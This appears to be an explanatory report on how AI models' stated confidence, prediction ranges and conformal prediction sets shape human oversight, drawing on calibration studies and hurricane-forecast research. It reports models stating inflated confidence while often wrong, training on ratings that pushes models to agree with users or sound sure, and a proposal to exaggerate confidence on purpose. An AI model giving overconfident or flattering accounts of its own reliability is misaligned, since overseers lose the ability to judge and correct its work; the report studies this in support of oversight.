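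Most benchmarks also encourage guessing, because they give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". Of the ten popular benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues examined, nine gave no credit for admitting ignorance. A later version of the work, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), shows the effect on a set of factual questions. OpenAI's o4-mini answered almost all of them and got more than three-quarters wrong, yet it scored slightly higher on accuracy than GPT-5-mini, which made far fewer errors because it often declined to answer.

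One proposed remedy is for the question itself to state the penalty for a wrong answer. If a wrong answer loses 9 points and a right one earns 1, a model with probability p of being right has an expected score of p − 9(1 − p) from answering, which is positive only if p is above 90%.

This explains why models guess, but it doesn't explain as well why they attach high percentages to their guesses. A model could guess and add "30% confident" without losing a point. But the benchmark doesn't reward it for getting the 30% right, and other parts of training may push the figure up.

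Training models on people's ratings of answers can make them adjust their confidence to agree with the user, according to *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026). The paper also cites a finding that chat models are more confident in an answer presented as their own than in the same answer supplied by the user. Raters may also reward confidence, which would teach a model trained on their ratings to sound confident. In *Too Sure for Our Own Good* (Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues, 2026), people rated the usefulness of an AI's advice from 1 to 4. Confident advice averaged 2.48 and unconfident advice 1.87. Whether the confidence matched the advice's correctness made much less difference (2.21 against 2.09).

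Finally, a model's stated confidence may be wrong in cases unlike its training data. Suppose a company has modified a public software library, and an agent has seen only the public version. The agent may write a call to a function that the company removed and give that call 95% confidence. Both the code and the confidence would be wrong because the agent learned from a version that has the function.

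### How far can current models' figures be trusted?

*Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026), published in September, tested models from six companies on questions that they answered as agents. In some questions the evidence was clean and in others it was buried. OpenAI's GPT-5.6-sol stated its confidence as follows:

| Evidence | Stated confidence | Answers | Average stated confidence | Share right |
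|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 90–100% | 123 | 98.5% | 83% |
| Buried | 90–100% | 118 | 98.4% | 81% |
| Buried | 80–89% | 3 | 86% | 33% |
| Buried | 60–79% | 2 | 75% | 0% |

The model was overconfident by about 16 percentage points, and its confidence was a poor guide to which answers were right. When the evidence was buried, it gave 26 wrong answers and stated at least 90% confidence in 22 of them. A reviewer who checked only the answers below 90% would check five, find four errors and miss 22. Anthropic's Fable 5 did better. It spread its answers over more levels of confidence, and was close to calibrated on clean evidence and mildly overconfident on buried evidence.

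Results differ on other tasks. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) had models fill gaps in proofs and state how sure they were. GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 and Claude Opus 4.5 had expected calibration errors of 12 to 13 percentage points. At the highest level of confidence, GPT-5.2's stated confidence was off by less than 1 point, Claude Opus 4.5's by 5 and Gemini 3.1's by 12. The other models were badly overconfident at that level. Gemini 3 was the second-best model at the task but was still poorly calibrated, with an error of 27 points.

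GPT-5.2's highest stated confidence was almost exactly right on proofs, but a later OpenAI model's was far too high on questions. An overseer therefore can't assume that a confidence figure she has learned to trust will stay reliable when the model or task changes.

### Measuring confidence from outside

A model's stated confidence is its assessment of its own work, so the same mistake can affect both the answer and the confidence figure, as happened with the removed function. The figure can also become less reliable because people use it. If reviewers approve more changes when the agent states high confidence, and the developer trains the next version on their decisions, that training rewards higher stated confidence whether or not the code is better.

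An outside measurement avoids both problems. Someone gives the model cases with known answers, records its confidence, and counts how often it is right. *ConfidenceBench* (2026), which tests models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, reports the average difference between confidence and outcome:

G = (1/n) × Σ (c − Y)

A positive G means overconfidence. For GPT-5.6-sol's 123 answers on clean evidence, mean stated confidence was 0.985 and accuracy was 0.829, so G is about 0.16. G can be zero even when confidence is poorly calibrated, because overconfidence on hard cases can cancel underconfidence on easy ones. It therefore needs to be read alongside the calibration error or Brier score.

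Counting correct answers doesn't depend on the model's ability to assess itself, but it does require enough cases. With 83% of 123 answers right, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 76% to 90%. That is enough to reject the stated confidence of 98.5%, but an overseer still can't tell whether one answer in five is wrong or one in eight. The test cases must also resemble the cases she will see.

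Once a developer has these measurements, recalibration consists of replacing each stated figure with the observed rate. Suppose a model has assessed 1,000 past code changes:

| Stated confidence | Changes | Right | Corrected confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 500 | 450 | 90% |
| 90% | 300 | 225 | 75% |
| 70% | 200 | 100 | 50% |

If a model uses many different confidence figures, the developer can correct them by fitting a curve, as in Platt scaling. Suppose a check takes 20 minutes and finds any fault, and a missed fault wastes 100 minutes. A reviewer should then check any change with more than a 20% chance of a fault. If she believes the stated figures, she checks only the 200 changes marked 70%. These checks take 4,000 minutes, and the 125 faults among the other changes waste another 12,500. With the corrected figures, she also checks the 300 changes marked 90%. She then spends 10,000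 minutes on checks and loses 5,000 to missed faults, which saves 1,500 minutes.

Recalibration leaves the changes in the same order from most to least doubtful, so it doesn't improve discrimination. With GPT-5.6-sol, it would turn nearly every stated confidence into about 82%.

A correction also goes out of date. If the company replaces the model, or starts using the agent on a kind of code that was missing from the 1,000 changes, the right-hand column may no longer be accurate.

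### What people do with a wrong figure

Fregosi and colleagues gave 184 people 20 logic puzzles. For each, people chose one of five answers, saw a simulated AI's answer with high, medium or low confidence, and could then change their own. The AI was right on ten puzzles. Its confidence matched its correctness on eight of the 20, where it was right with high confidence or wrong with low confidence. On seven, it was wrong with high confidence or right with low confidence, and on the other five its confidence was medium.

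Seeing the advice raised people's accuracy by 20 percentage points when the stated confidence was correct and by 2 points when it was reversed. Reversing the confidence increased both over-reliance and under-reliance. The measure of over-reliance, which compares how often people abandoned a right answer for wrong advice with how often they kept it, rose from 0.14 to 0.46. The corresponding measure of under-reliance, for people who started with a wrong answer and received right advice, rose from 0.54 to 6.29.

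Fregosi and colleagues call the two conditions calibrated and miscalibrated, but both are more extreme than those words usually imply. A calibrated AI that gives 100 answers at 90% confidence is wrong about ten times. In this experiment, confidence was a perfect guide to whether the advice was right in one condition and perfectly misleading in the other. Everyone also saw the same puzzles with the same advice, so some of the difference may come from the puzzles. The experiment shows that people make mistakes by relying on misleading confidence, but an ordinary overconfident AI would probably do less harm.

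*Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2024) tested a milder and more realistic error. People decided whether photographs showed New York, Chicago or San Francisco, then saw an AI's answer and confidence, and then gave a final answer. The AI was right 70% of the time for everyone, but its average confidence was 60%, 70% or 80%, depending on the group. Each person judged ten practice photographs and then 30 more.

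In the first experiment, 126 people practised without learning whether they or the AI had been right. In the second, another 126 learned in advance whether the AI was overconfident, underconfident or well calibrated, and received feedback during practice.

| AI's average confidence | Warning and feedback | People who recognised the error | Advice adopted | Gain in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
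| 60% (too low) | no | 29% | 40% | 6.5 points |
| 70% (accurate) | no | – | 57% | 11.9 points |
| 80% (too high) | no | 26% | 70% | 7.2 points |
| 60% (too low) | yes | 76% | 45% | 7.0 points |
| 70% (accurate) | yes | – | 59% | 12.5 points |
| 80% (too high) | yes | 74% | 46% | 8.0 points |

Without help, most people thought a wrong confidence figure was about right. They followed the overconfident AI too often and the underconfident one too rarely, and their accuracy improved by about 5 points less than that of people shown an accurate figure. People working alone were right about 65% of the time on these photographs. The 11.9-point gain with an accurate figure would take them to about 77%, better than they or the AI could do alone, so people shown a wrong figure lost a good part of the benefit of working with the AI.

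The warning helped people recognise that the stated confidence was wrong, but it did not help them make better decisions. People who learned that the AI was overconfident adopted its advice less often than people whose AI stated its confidence accurately, although the two AIs were equally good. They made fewer errors of over-reliance but more of under-reliance, and their accuracy did not significantly improve. People who learned that the AI was *under*confident should have followed it more, since it was right more often than its stated confidence implied. Instead, they trusted its predictions less than people without the warning did, and adopted its advice about as often. They seem to have taken the inaccurate confidence as a sign that the AI was bad at the task.

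The wording of the warning may have contributed. Its example of overconfidence was an AI that stated 90% confidence and was right 70% of the time. That is a gap of 20 points, but the real gap was 10. Someone who took the example literally would have read an 80% as 60%. A warning with the right number might have worked better, but Li and colleagues did not test one.

### Can overseers learn to correct the figure themselves?

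An overseer who works with the same AI for months might learn how often it is right when it states 90% confidence. Li and Steyvers (2026), in *Learning to Trust*, tested whether people can learn this with feedback after every answer. Each of 200 people completed 50 trials. In each trial, they watched a one-second animation of coloured dots, saw an AI's answer about which colour was most common, along with its confidence, and judged whether the AI was right. The colours were equally common, so people could succeed only by learning how confidence related to correctness.

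The AI was right half the time for everyone, but each person saw one of four relationships:

| AI's confidence | Correct judgements, first ten trials | Correct judgements, last ten trials |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 62% | 86% |
| Too high | 55% | 87% |
| Too low | 62% | 88% |
| Reversed (more confident when wrong) | 42% | 69% |

People whose AI stated too much or too little confidence learned to allow for it, and ended up about as accurate as those with the standard AI. Reversed confidence was much harder to allow for. In that group, 44% failed to get above 60% correct over the last 20 trials, compared with under 15% in each of the other groups.

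Li and Steyvers describe the learning with a linear-in-log-odds model, in which a person converts the AI's confidence c into her own estimate v of the chance that it is right:

log(v / (1 − v)) = b + w × log(c / (1 − c))

Here b is her general trust in the AI and w is how strongly she responds to its confidence. If b = 0 and w = 1, she accepts the stated confidence as it is. A negative w means she trusts the AI less when it is more confident.

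In the overconfident group, b started at 0.62 on average and w at about 0.55. When the AI stated 60%, the log-odds were log(0.6/0.4) = 0.41, so the right-hand side was 0.62 + 0.55 × 0.41 = 0.84, which gives v = 70%. By the end, b had fallen to −1.9 and w had risen to about 2.8, so the right-hand side was −1.9 + 2.8 × 0.41 = −0.76, which gives v = 32%. People had learned to treat the AI's 60% as a sign that it was probably wrong. In this group it was wrong nearly every time it stated 60%, so v could have been even lower.

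The formula has the same form as Platt scaling applied to the log-odds of the AI's confidence. People were doing roughly what a developer does when fitting a calibration curve, but in their heads, from 50 cases they had no record of.

The participants had ideal conditions for learning how the confidence scores related to accuracy, though. Li and Steyvers generated the scores so that those for right and wrong answers barely overlapped, and someone who knew the pattern could have judged 97% of the answers correctly. Half the answers were wrong, so participants saw about 25 errors in nine minutes, and they learned of each one immediately. A reviewer whose AI is right 90% of the time would need feedback on 250 answers to see as many errors. If she accepts most changes without reading them and a colleague later audits one in 20, it would take 5,000 accepted changes to get feedback on 250, and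 the developer may have replaced the model by then.

Li and Steyvers did not test delayed or missing feedback, but their model suggests that a person who never sees outcomes keeps the beliefs she started with. After each outcome, b changes by a learning rate times the error g − v, where g is 1 if the AI was right and 0 if it was wrong, and w changes in a similar way. Without an outcome there is no error, so neither changes. This fits the first experiment by Li and colleagues, in which most people who practised without feedback never noticed that the confidence was wrong.

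Faults that stay hidden may be worse than missing feedback. Suppose a reviewer thinks a change has a 90% chance of being right and accepts it. If it is faulty and she finds out at once, the error is 0 − 0.9 = −0.9 and her trust falls sharply. If nobody notices the fault, she counts the change as a success, the error is 1 − 0.9 = +0.1, and her trust rises. If 80% of the changes marked 90% are right and only a quarter of the faults are ever found, 95% of the changes will appear to succeed, and she would conclude that the AI is underconfident when it is actually overconfident.

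More experience can't fix this, because the outcomes are misleading. Later checks on a random sample of accepted changes could fix it. The developer could also use the results to recalibrate the stated confidence for everyone, which seems a better use of them than leaving each reviewer to work out her own correction.

### What forecast errors do to trust

Weather forecasters have long worried that people will lose trust in them when a forecast is wrong or when they revise it. Burgeno and Joslyn (2020), in *The Impact of Weather Forecast Inconsistency on User Trust*, compared how error and revision affect trust in three experiments with almost 700 students. The students saw Monday and Tuesday forecasts of Wednesday's snowfall, advised schools whether to close, and then learned how much snow fell.

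Errors reduced trust more than revisions did. In the first experiment, trust on a six-point scale averaged 3.35 after accurate forecasts and 2.93 after inaccurate ones, compared with 3.21 after forecasts that stayed the same and 3.07 after revised ones. Students trusted a forecast that changed and turned out right more than one that stayed the same and turned out wrong (3.25 against 2.96). In the third experiment, the difference was in the same direction but small enough to be due to chance.

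Some students in the first experiment also saw a forecast probability of at least six inches of snow, ranging from 30% to 60%. These probabilities were useless because that much snow fell half the time whatever the forecast. They had no significant effect on trust.

Calibrated probabilities did help in a later experiment. Burgeno and Joslyn (2023), in *The Impact of Forecast Inconsistency and Probabilistic Forecasts on Users' Trust*, gave 398 students 130 pairs of forecasts adapted from a real snowstorm. Each inch of error raised the odds of a lower trust rating by 17% when students saw only the expected snowfall, and by 13% when they also saw the chance of six inches or more. They suggest that a forecast seems "less wrong" when it misses if it included uncertainty. This time, revisions to the forecast slightly increased trust. The probability also improved decisions slightly. Students lost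 2 points for closing a school. On average, they lost 1.43 points more than they would have with the best choice when they saw the probability, and 1.47 more when they didn't.

This suggests that an AI agent should lower its stated confidence as soon as a test fails, even if it was confident an hour earlier. If it keeps the figure steady to seem reliable, it risks losing more trust if the answer proves wrong.

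The snow experiments provide less evidence about how trust recovers. In the first one, distrust caused by revisions rarely built up over successive forecasts from the same provider, but the ratings don't show how many accurate forecasts it takes to make up for a bad one. For AI confidence, Li and Steyvers's model allows a rough estimate. With the average values for the overconfident group, a person at the end of the experiment believes an answer marked 80% has an 88% chance of being right. One wrong answer marked 80% lowers this to 82%, and about three right ones restore it. Trust could therefore recover quickly if people see every outcome, but a reviewer who stops using the AI's answers after a bad error may see few of its later successes.

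### Correct the figure, label it or hide it

A developer who knows that a model's stated confidence is wrong can correct it, warn people about it or remove it. No experiment described here compares all three. Li and colleagues, for instance, had no group that saw the AI's answers without a stated confidence, so their results can't show whether giving people a wrong figure is worse than giving them none.

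Correcting the stated confidence has the best support. People shown an accurate figure gained the most in both of Li and colleagues' experiments, and they didn't need to understand calibration to benefit. To correct it, the developer needs enough cases with known answers that are similar to those the overseer will see. The display should also state the reference class, as in "81% of 118 similar answers were right".

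Some researchers have proposed exaggerating the confidence on purpose. Fregosi and colleagues cite work by Vodrahalli and colleagues in which overstating an AI's confidence sometimes made people more accurate, because people don't respond to probabilities as an ideal user would. This might suit a task where errors have the same consequences for everyone. But it would mislead an overseer who compares the stated confidence with her own threshold for acting, and she would have good reason to distrust the system if she found out.

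When the stated confidence can be corrected, correcting it is better than adding a warning label. A label such as "This AI is overconfident" leaves the reviewer to guess by how much, and people overcorrected in Li and colleagues' second experiment. A label may still be the only honest option for a new model that nobody has tested on the task. It should then make clear that the problem is with the confidence and not necessarily with the answers, since people tend to confuse the two.

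Hiding the confidence figure makes sense when it barely distinguishes right answers from wrong ones, because correction can't fix that. It may also make sense when the cases differ too much from the tested ones for any correction to be reliable. In the photograph-sorting experiment by Tejeda Lemus and colleagues, people did worse when they saw the confidence of the least accurate and worst-calibrated AI. An overall error rate can replace the individual figures. If a model gives 98% confidence for almost every answer and about 80% are right, one line at the top of the reviewer's queue, "about one in five of these answers is wrong", would be more useful than 98% beside each answer.

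## Is it better to show a range, a set of answers or many possible outcomes?

An overseer can learn from a confidence figure how likely one answer is to be right, but not what else might be true. An AI can instead show her the alternatives, as a range of values, a list of possible answers or several complete outcomes. The best-documented case is the hurricane cone, a range drawn on a map that millions of Americans check when a storm approaches.

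### How forecasters build the hurricane cone

The US National Hurricane Center forecasts where a storm's centre will be at eight times over the next five days. Around each position it draws a circle just large enough to contain two-thirds of its forecast errors at that lead time over the previous five years. The forecast cone is the area these circles sweep out. *Definition of the NHC Track Forecast Cone* lists the circles' radii for Atlantic storms in 2026 as 39 nautical miles at 24 hours, 95 at 72 hours and 200 at 120 hours.

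The cone widens because later positions are harder to forecast. It doesn't show the storm's size or where rain, wind or flooding will occur. Every Atlantic storm in a season gets the same circles, so the cone's width can't show that a particular storm is unusually hard to predict. The reference class is all recent Atlantic forecasts, and the storm's centre ended up outside the circle in about a third of them.

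Even specialists misstate what the two-thirds means. *Effects of ensemble and summary displays on interpretations of geospatial uncertainty data* (Padilla, Ruginski and Creem-Regehr, 2017) states that places inside the cone have a 66% likelihood of being struck by the storm's centre. The figure is the chance that the centre will be somewhere in the circle, and the chance for any one town is much lower. Two towns on opposite sides of the cone can't both have a 66% chance, because the centre will normally pass over one at most. People in Eugene, Oregon, also confused a point with an area when they read rain forecasts.

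### A growing storm and a safe outside

*An Interdisciplinary Approach to Evaluate Public Comprehension of the "Cone of Uncertainty" Graphic* (Evans, Broad and colleagues, 2021) reports a 2019 survey in which 2,847 Florida residents saw a storm forecast cone. 44% thought the graphic showed the storm's forecast size, 48% thought it predicted no damage outside the cone, and 48% thought the cone contained every possible path. Only 18% answered all four questions about the cone correctly.

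These were true-or-false questions, so someone guessing would be wrong half the time. The 48% could mean that about half of Floridians hold the false belief, or that hardly anyone knew the answer and most guessed. Some people may also have answered carelessly, since more people were "most worried" by the letter for a tropical depression than by the letter for a major hurricane.

Experiments give better evidence that the cone's shape itself misleads people. In a study by Ruginski and colleagues, people estimated the damage a storm would do to an oil rig from one of five displays: three versions of the cone, a single line, or an ensemble of many possible tracks. *Uncertainty Visualization by Representative Sampling from Prediction Ensembles* (Liu, Boone and colleagues, 2017) reports that about 70% of those who saw a cone said the storm was getting larger, compared with 31% of those who saw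 tracks. Shading the cone to show where the storm was more likely to go made no difference to the damage estimates.

Padilla and colleagues then asked 82 students directly about the storm's size. Each saw either a cone or a set of tracks, with the storm's starting size marked, and chose one of nine circles to show how big it would be when it reached an oil rig. Neither display contained any information about a change in size. At the centre of the forecast, students who saw the cone expected the storm to grow by about 0.7 of a step more on the nine-circle scale than students who saw tracks. Another 96 students judged wind speed instead, and those who saw the cone expected stronger winds. Afterwards, across both groups, 70% of the students who had seen the cone said their display showed the storm growing, but so did 39% of those who had seen tracks.

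The belief that places outside a hurricane's forecast cone are safe is potentially more dangerous. *Check out the brand-new hurricane 'cone of uncertainty' graphics arriving this season* (Henson, 2026) describes Hurricane Ian, which veered towards the right-hand edge of its cone in 2022 and came ashore near Fort Myers. Less than 36 hours earlier, the official track had pointed near Tampa Bay. The storm surge caused major flooding well outside the cone. Ian killed at least 161 people, but nobody knows how many of them had relied on the cone's edge to judge whether they were safe.

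Explanations seem to help little. The hurricane forecast cone has carried a printed note that it "does not show the size of the storm" and that hazards can occur outside it (Scientific American, *Visualizing Uncertain Weather*). In their review *Uncertainty Visualization*, Padilla, Kay and Hullman (2020) find that people treat the area inside a boundary as dangerous and places just outside it as safe, and that errors in reading intervals persist even after extensive instruction.

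### The error that tracks introduce

Drawing many tracks removes the edge, but the lines may or may not cross the viewer's home. They are only a sample of the paths the storm could take, and a different sample would put them in slightly different places. A town under a line is therefore in no more danger than a town in the gap beside it.

Padilla and colleagues tested whether people understand this. They showed 43 students pairs of oil rigs about 100 km apart and asked which would suffer more damage. The right answer was always the rig closer to the centre of the forecast, and each display had a track drawn through one of the two rigs. Students chose the farther rig in 12 of 688 trials (2%) when the track crossed the closer one, and in 304 of 688 (44%) when it crossed the farther one. The track attracted people at least as strongly in a repeat with 35 other students, who could also answer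 "equal damage". Excluding those answers, they chose the farther rig in 57% of the trials where the track crossed it.

Liu and colleagues partly solve this by showing points instead of lines. They select a few of the storm's possible positions at one moment, far enough apart to see clearly but still closer together where the storm is most likely to be. To do this, they stretch the map until the positions are evenly spread, choose well-separated points, and reverse the stretching. The spread of the points shows the uncertainty, so the size of each symbol can show the size of the storm. In their experiment, this significantly reduced confusion between uncertainty and storm size. However, a point can still land on someone's town and might attract the same attention as a line.

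### What changed in 2026

In 2026 the Hurricane Center changed its standard cone to show watches and warnings inland as well as on the coast. It also made the whole cone solid white, whereas days four and five had previously been dotted (National Weather Service, *Service Change Notice 26-27*, 2026). In Evans and colleagues' survey, 58% of the Floridians mistakenly thought the dots showed the storm at its largest.

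Researchers at Florida State University surveyed people in Florida and Georgia to compare the hurricane graphic that includes inland warnings with the old one. People who saw the new graphic were better at identifying areas under a watch but no better at identifying areas under a warning, according to the university's *FSU study finds new hurricane graphic helps people identify watch areas*. Their perception of the risk and their intention to protect themselves did not change.

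The Center also tested a cone during the 2026 season that is meant to contain the storm's centre 90% of the time instead of 67%. It uses ellipses rather than circles, because errors in forecasting a storm's speed tend to be larger than errors in forecasting its direction. Henson reports that the new cone is therefore longer but not much wider. People would still be wrong to treat the edge as a firm limit, but the storm's centre would cross it less often.

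A 90% range needs to be checked against outcomes. The National Hurricane Center bases one axis of each ellipse on the 90th percentile of errors in speed and the other on the 90th percentile of errors in direction. If it uses those percentiles as the axes, fewer than 90% of storms will fall inside the ellipse, because a storm can be within one limit but beyond the other.

### Dots to count and outcomes to watch

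Any boundary drawn at a fixed probability suits only some users, because users differ in how likely an outcome must be before they act on it. Showing the whole distribution lets each user apply their own threshold.

A quantile dot plot shows possible outcomes as dots that people can count. To draw one for a bus's arrival time, a designer divides the forecast into 20 equally likely parts and puts a dot at the time each part represents, stacking dots that fall close together. Each dot represents a 5% chance. Someone who will accept a 10% risk of missing the bus can get to the stop at a time with only two dots before it. Someone with an important appointment might allow only one.

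*When(ish) is My Bus?* (Kay, Kola and colleagues, 2016) found that people's probability estimates varied less with dot plots than with smooth curves, by a factor of about 1.15. *Uncertainty Displays Using Quantile Dotplots or CDFs Improve Transit Decision-Making* (Fernandes, Walls and colleagues, 2018) then tested decisions. People chose when to leave for a bus and earned money for choosing well. With a plot of 50 dots, their expected earnings were 97% of the best possible, 5 percentage points more than with an arrival time alone, and their decisions were more consistent.

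A curve showing the chance that the bus would have arrived by each moment worked nearly as well as the dots. Both worked better than written probabilities, whose usefulness depended on which probability the text gave. This would make sense if people have different thresholds, because a sentence such as "90% chance of arriving after 8:05" helps only those whose threshold it matches.

Another method shows possible outcomes one at a time. *Visual Reasoning Strategies for Effect Size Judgments and Decisions*, by Kale and colleagues (2020), compared such animations with intervals, smooth curves and dot plots. The animation looped through 20 outcomes at 2.5 per second, so viewers could see how often something happened without reading a probability. The displays that gave people the least biased estimates of effect size did not lead to the best decisions. A designer who tests only whether people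 read a display correctly could therefore choose one that leads to worse decisions.

The psychologist Jessica Witt proposes replacing or covering the hurricane forecast cone with animated dots, known as "zoomies". She told FOX Weather that many variations seemed to work equally well (*'Zoomies' could lead to better understanding of hurricane forecasts, study finds*).

### Ranges around an AI's forecast

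AI forecasts of quantities are usually shown as a line with a shaded band around it. *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (Rollwagen, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) tested such a band with 16 hospital staff, 12 of whom plan shifts. The prototype predicted how many nurses each shift would need and how many would be absent, with a band showing the 95% prediction interval. Users could click a help button to read that a wider band meant a less certain forecast.

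People were asked to find particular days, and their answers received an F1 score, which is 1 if they name all the right days and no others:

| What people saw | Days that needed action | *Most* certain days for care demand | *Least* certain days for absences | Confidence in their decisions (1 to 7) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast only | 0.96 | – | – | 5.0 |
| Forecast with band | 0.94 | 0.38 | 0.31 | 3.9 |
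| Band and last month's results | 0.94 | 0.28 | 0.50 | 4.4 |

Most participants could not read the band, even though they only had to compare its width on different days. The band also made them significantly less confident than the plain forecast did. Lower confidence might be appropriate if the forecasts were uncertain, but Rollwagen and colleagues drew the bands by hand to suit the questions. The prototype already highlighted the days that needed action, so the study can't show whether a band leads to better staffing.

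A simple rating of uncertainty may work better than a plot of the possible outcomes. In *Evaluating the Impact of Uncertainty Visualization on Model Reliance* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2023), people predicted applicants' chances of admission to graduate school, using either their own estimate or a model's. Each person saw the model's uncertainty sometimes as a violin plot, a shape that is widest at the likeliest values, and sometimes as a row of question marks, like a star rating. The question marks did more to align people's use of the model with its uncertainty. Showing uncertainty changed how often people adopted the model's prediction when uncertainty was low, but neither display had a significant effect when it was high, which is when an overseer would most need to hesitate.

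### How conformal prediction builds a set of answers

When the possible answers are categories, the equivalent of a range is a prediction set. This is a list built to contain the right answer at a stated rate, usually with conformal prediction. Suppose an AI diagnoses why a software test failed, and the cause could be a bug in the code change, a faulty test or a server problem. The developer wants the list to include the true cause 80% of the time.

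1. She collects past failures with known causes that the AI did not train on. Here there are nine.
2. For each, she records the probability that the AI gave to the true cause. From highest to lowest, these are 95%, 90%, 88%, 80%, 70%, 55%, 40%, 20% and 10%.
3. She calculates k = ⌈(n + 1) × 0.8⌉, where n is the number of cases and the brackets mean rounding up. With nine cases, k is 8. The eighth-highest probability, 20%, becomes the cut-off.
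4. For each new failure, the system lists every cause to which the AI gives at least 20%.

| New failure | Bug in the change | Faulty test | Server problem | Prediction set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 85% | 10% | 5% | bug |
| B | 55% | 35% | 10% | bug, faulty test |
| C | 45% | 30% | 25% | all three |

A new failure and the nine old ones can be ranked from highest to lowest by the probability the AI gave to the true cause. If the new failure is the same kind of case as the others, it is equally likely to have any of the ten ranks. The list omits its true cause only if it ranks ninth or tenth, so the chance of an omission is 20%. This holds even if the AI's probabilities aren't calibrated. If the AI is often confidently wrong, it will have given very low probabilities to the true causes of some past failures, which lowers the cut-off and makes the lists longer.

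Nine cases are enough to guarantee the 80% rate mathematically, but they are too few in practice. The 80% is an average over all the sets of nine that the developer might have collected, and the rate for any particular set typically differs from it by about 12 percentage points. With 1,000 cases, the difference is about one point. A 95% rate needs at least 19 cases, because with fewer, only a list of every answer meets the guarantee.

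### What the guarantee leaves out

The guarantee is also an average over new cases. For unusual failures, the lists could leave out the true cause far more often than the stated rate suggests, just as a confidence figure can be calibrated overall but wrong for unusual cases.

Short lists can also be less reliable than the stated rate because a list of all three causes is always right, which raises the average. Suppose the stated rate is 80%, and 300 of 1,000 lists contain all three causes while the other 700 contain only one. Then only 500 of the 700 single answers are right, or 71%. If a check takes 20 minutes and a missed error wastes 80 minutes, a reviewer should check whenever the chance of error is above 25%. A reviewer who relies on the stated rate would put the chance of error at 20% and accept a single answer, but she should check it because the actual chance is 29%. A developer can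 prevent this mistake by measuring how often lists of each length are right and displaying the rate for each length.

The guarantee fails if new cases differ systematically from the calibration cases. This can happen when the company adopts a new software library, or when the reviewer receives only the failures that other people couldn't explain. The guarantee also fails if the company replaces the model without recalibrating, or if the calibration set contains wrongly recorded causes. If the true cause of a failure isn't one of the three options, no list can contain it.

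### Do prediction sets help people decide?

*Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making* (Cresswell, Sui and colleagues, 2024) reports a randomised trial in which people were more accurate with conformal sets than with fixed-size sets that contained the right answer equally often. The benefit therefore came from varying the size of the set, with few options in easy cases and more in hard ones. This comparison doesn't show that a set is better than a single answer with a calibrated confidence.

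Zhang, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues (2024) compared prediction sets with single answers in *Evaluating the Utility of Conformal Prediction Sets for AI-Advised Image Labeling*. On easy images, people who saw prediction sets were no more accurate, and sometimes less accurate, than people who saw the AI's top answer or a fixed number of top answers. Sets helped most on images unlike those the AI had learned from, especially when the sets were small. The guarantee that sets contain the correct answer at a stated rate doesn't extend to such images, so the benefit probably came from seeing plausible alternatives rather than from the stated rate.

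Both experiments let people choose an answer outside the set. *Designing Decision Support Systems Using Counterfactual Prediction Sets* (Straitouri and Gomez-Rodriguez, 2024) found, in a study of 2,751 people, that those who had to choose from the set did better than those who could choose an answer outside it.

With this restriction, a person's accuracy is the share of sets that contain the right answer multiplied by how often she picks it when it is there. Long lists rarely omit the right answer but leave her more chances to pick a wrong one. For example:

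| Sets containing the right answer | She picks it when it is there | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 80% | 76% |
| 90% | 90% | 81% |
| 80% | 95% | 76% |

An intermediate rate works best here, and a developer can find it only by testing people. Straitouri and Gomez-Rodriguez reduce the testing needed by assuming that someone who picks the right answer from a long list would also pick it from a shorter list that still contains it.

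Forcing an overseer to choose from the list is a strange way to oversee an AI, though. In the middle row, the list omits the right answer in one case in ten, so she must choose a wrong one even if she can see that every option is mistaken. The restriction makes sense when people overrule the AI badly and have little information that it lacks. An overseer who does have such information, like a code reviewer who knows about last night's server maintenance, should be able to write in her own answer.

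### When the length of the list is useful

A reviewer can use the length of each list to decide where to spend her time, provided that lengths vary and longer lists go with harder cases. If an AI discriminates poorly, nearly all its lists may be the same length. If there are hundreds of possible answers, a hard case could produce a list of 40, which would take her longer to read than working out the answer herself.

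A list also leaves out how likely each answer is. It looks the same whether the AI gives two causes probabilities of 75% and 20% or 50% and 45%, although the reviewer might act on the leading cause in the first case and investigate both in the second. *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (Hullman, Wu and colleagues, 2025) argues that it is unclear how a coverage guarantee relates to what a decision-maker wants to achieve.

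Real people might still do better with the list than with the full probabilities, just as the loan specialists did better with a simple cut-off. A reasonable compromise is to rank the answers, show a calibrated probability beside each, and use the conformal cut-off only to decide where the list stops.

For a yes-or-no decision, such as whether a change is safe to merge, a set of answers adds very little. It contains "safe", "unsafe" or both, and if it contains both, the reviewer learns only that the AI can't decide.

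### Several answers or several plans

Free text has no fixed list of possible answers, but a developer can sample several from the model. *Conformal Language Modeling* (Quach, Fisch and colleagues, 2023) extends the conformal method to this case. The system keeps sampling, discards poor or repetitive answers, and stops when, by a calibrated rule, the set probably contains at least one acceptable answer. Mohri and Hashimoto (2024), in *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees*, instead keep one answer and remove its least certain claims until what remains is entirely correct at the chosen rate. We can't infer from either guarantee whether readers make better decisions.

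*One vs. Many* (Lee, Son and colleagues, 2024) tested how well 252 people understood one or more AI-written passages answering the same question. When the passages were inconsistent, people thought less of the AI but understood the information better. The benefit was greater for people who read two passages than for those who read three, which suggests that the burden of extra answers grows quickly. Better understanding does not necessarily mean that people will decide correctly whether to rely on a passage.

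Like a hurricane track, an AI agent's plan is a sequence of steps that could go several ways. Before approving a database migration, an operator could see that seven of ten sampled plans back up the data before migrating it, two back it up afterwards and one never does. This summary would be easier to read than ten full plans and would show her the step where they differ.

The hurricane experiments suggest how she might misread such a display. She could give too much weight to one vivid plan, as students did to a track that crossed an oil rig, so the display should show how many samples each plan represents. She could also wrongly assume that anything missing from the samples won't happen, when a plan that the agent would choose 5% of the time has a 60% chance of not appearing in ten samples (0.95¹⁰). And if every sample rests on the same false belief about the database, all ten plans will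 fail even though they agree.

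## What do people do when the AI declines to answer?

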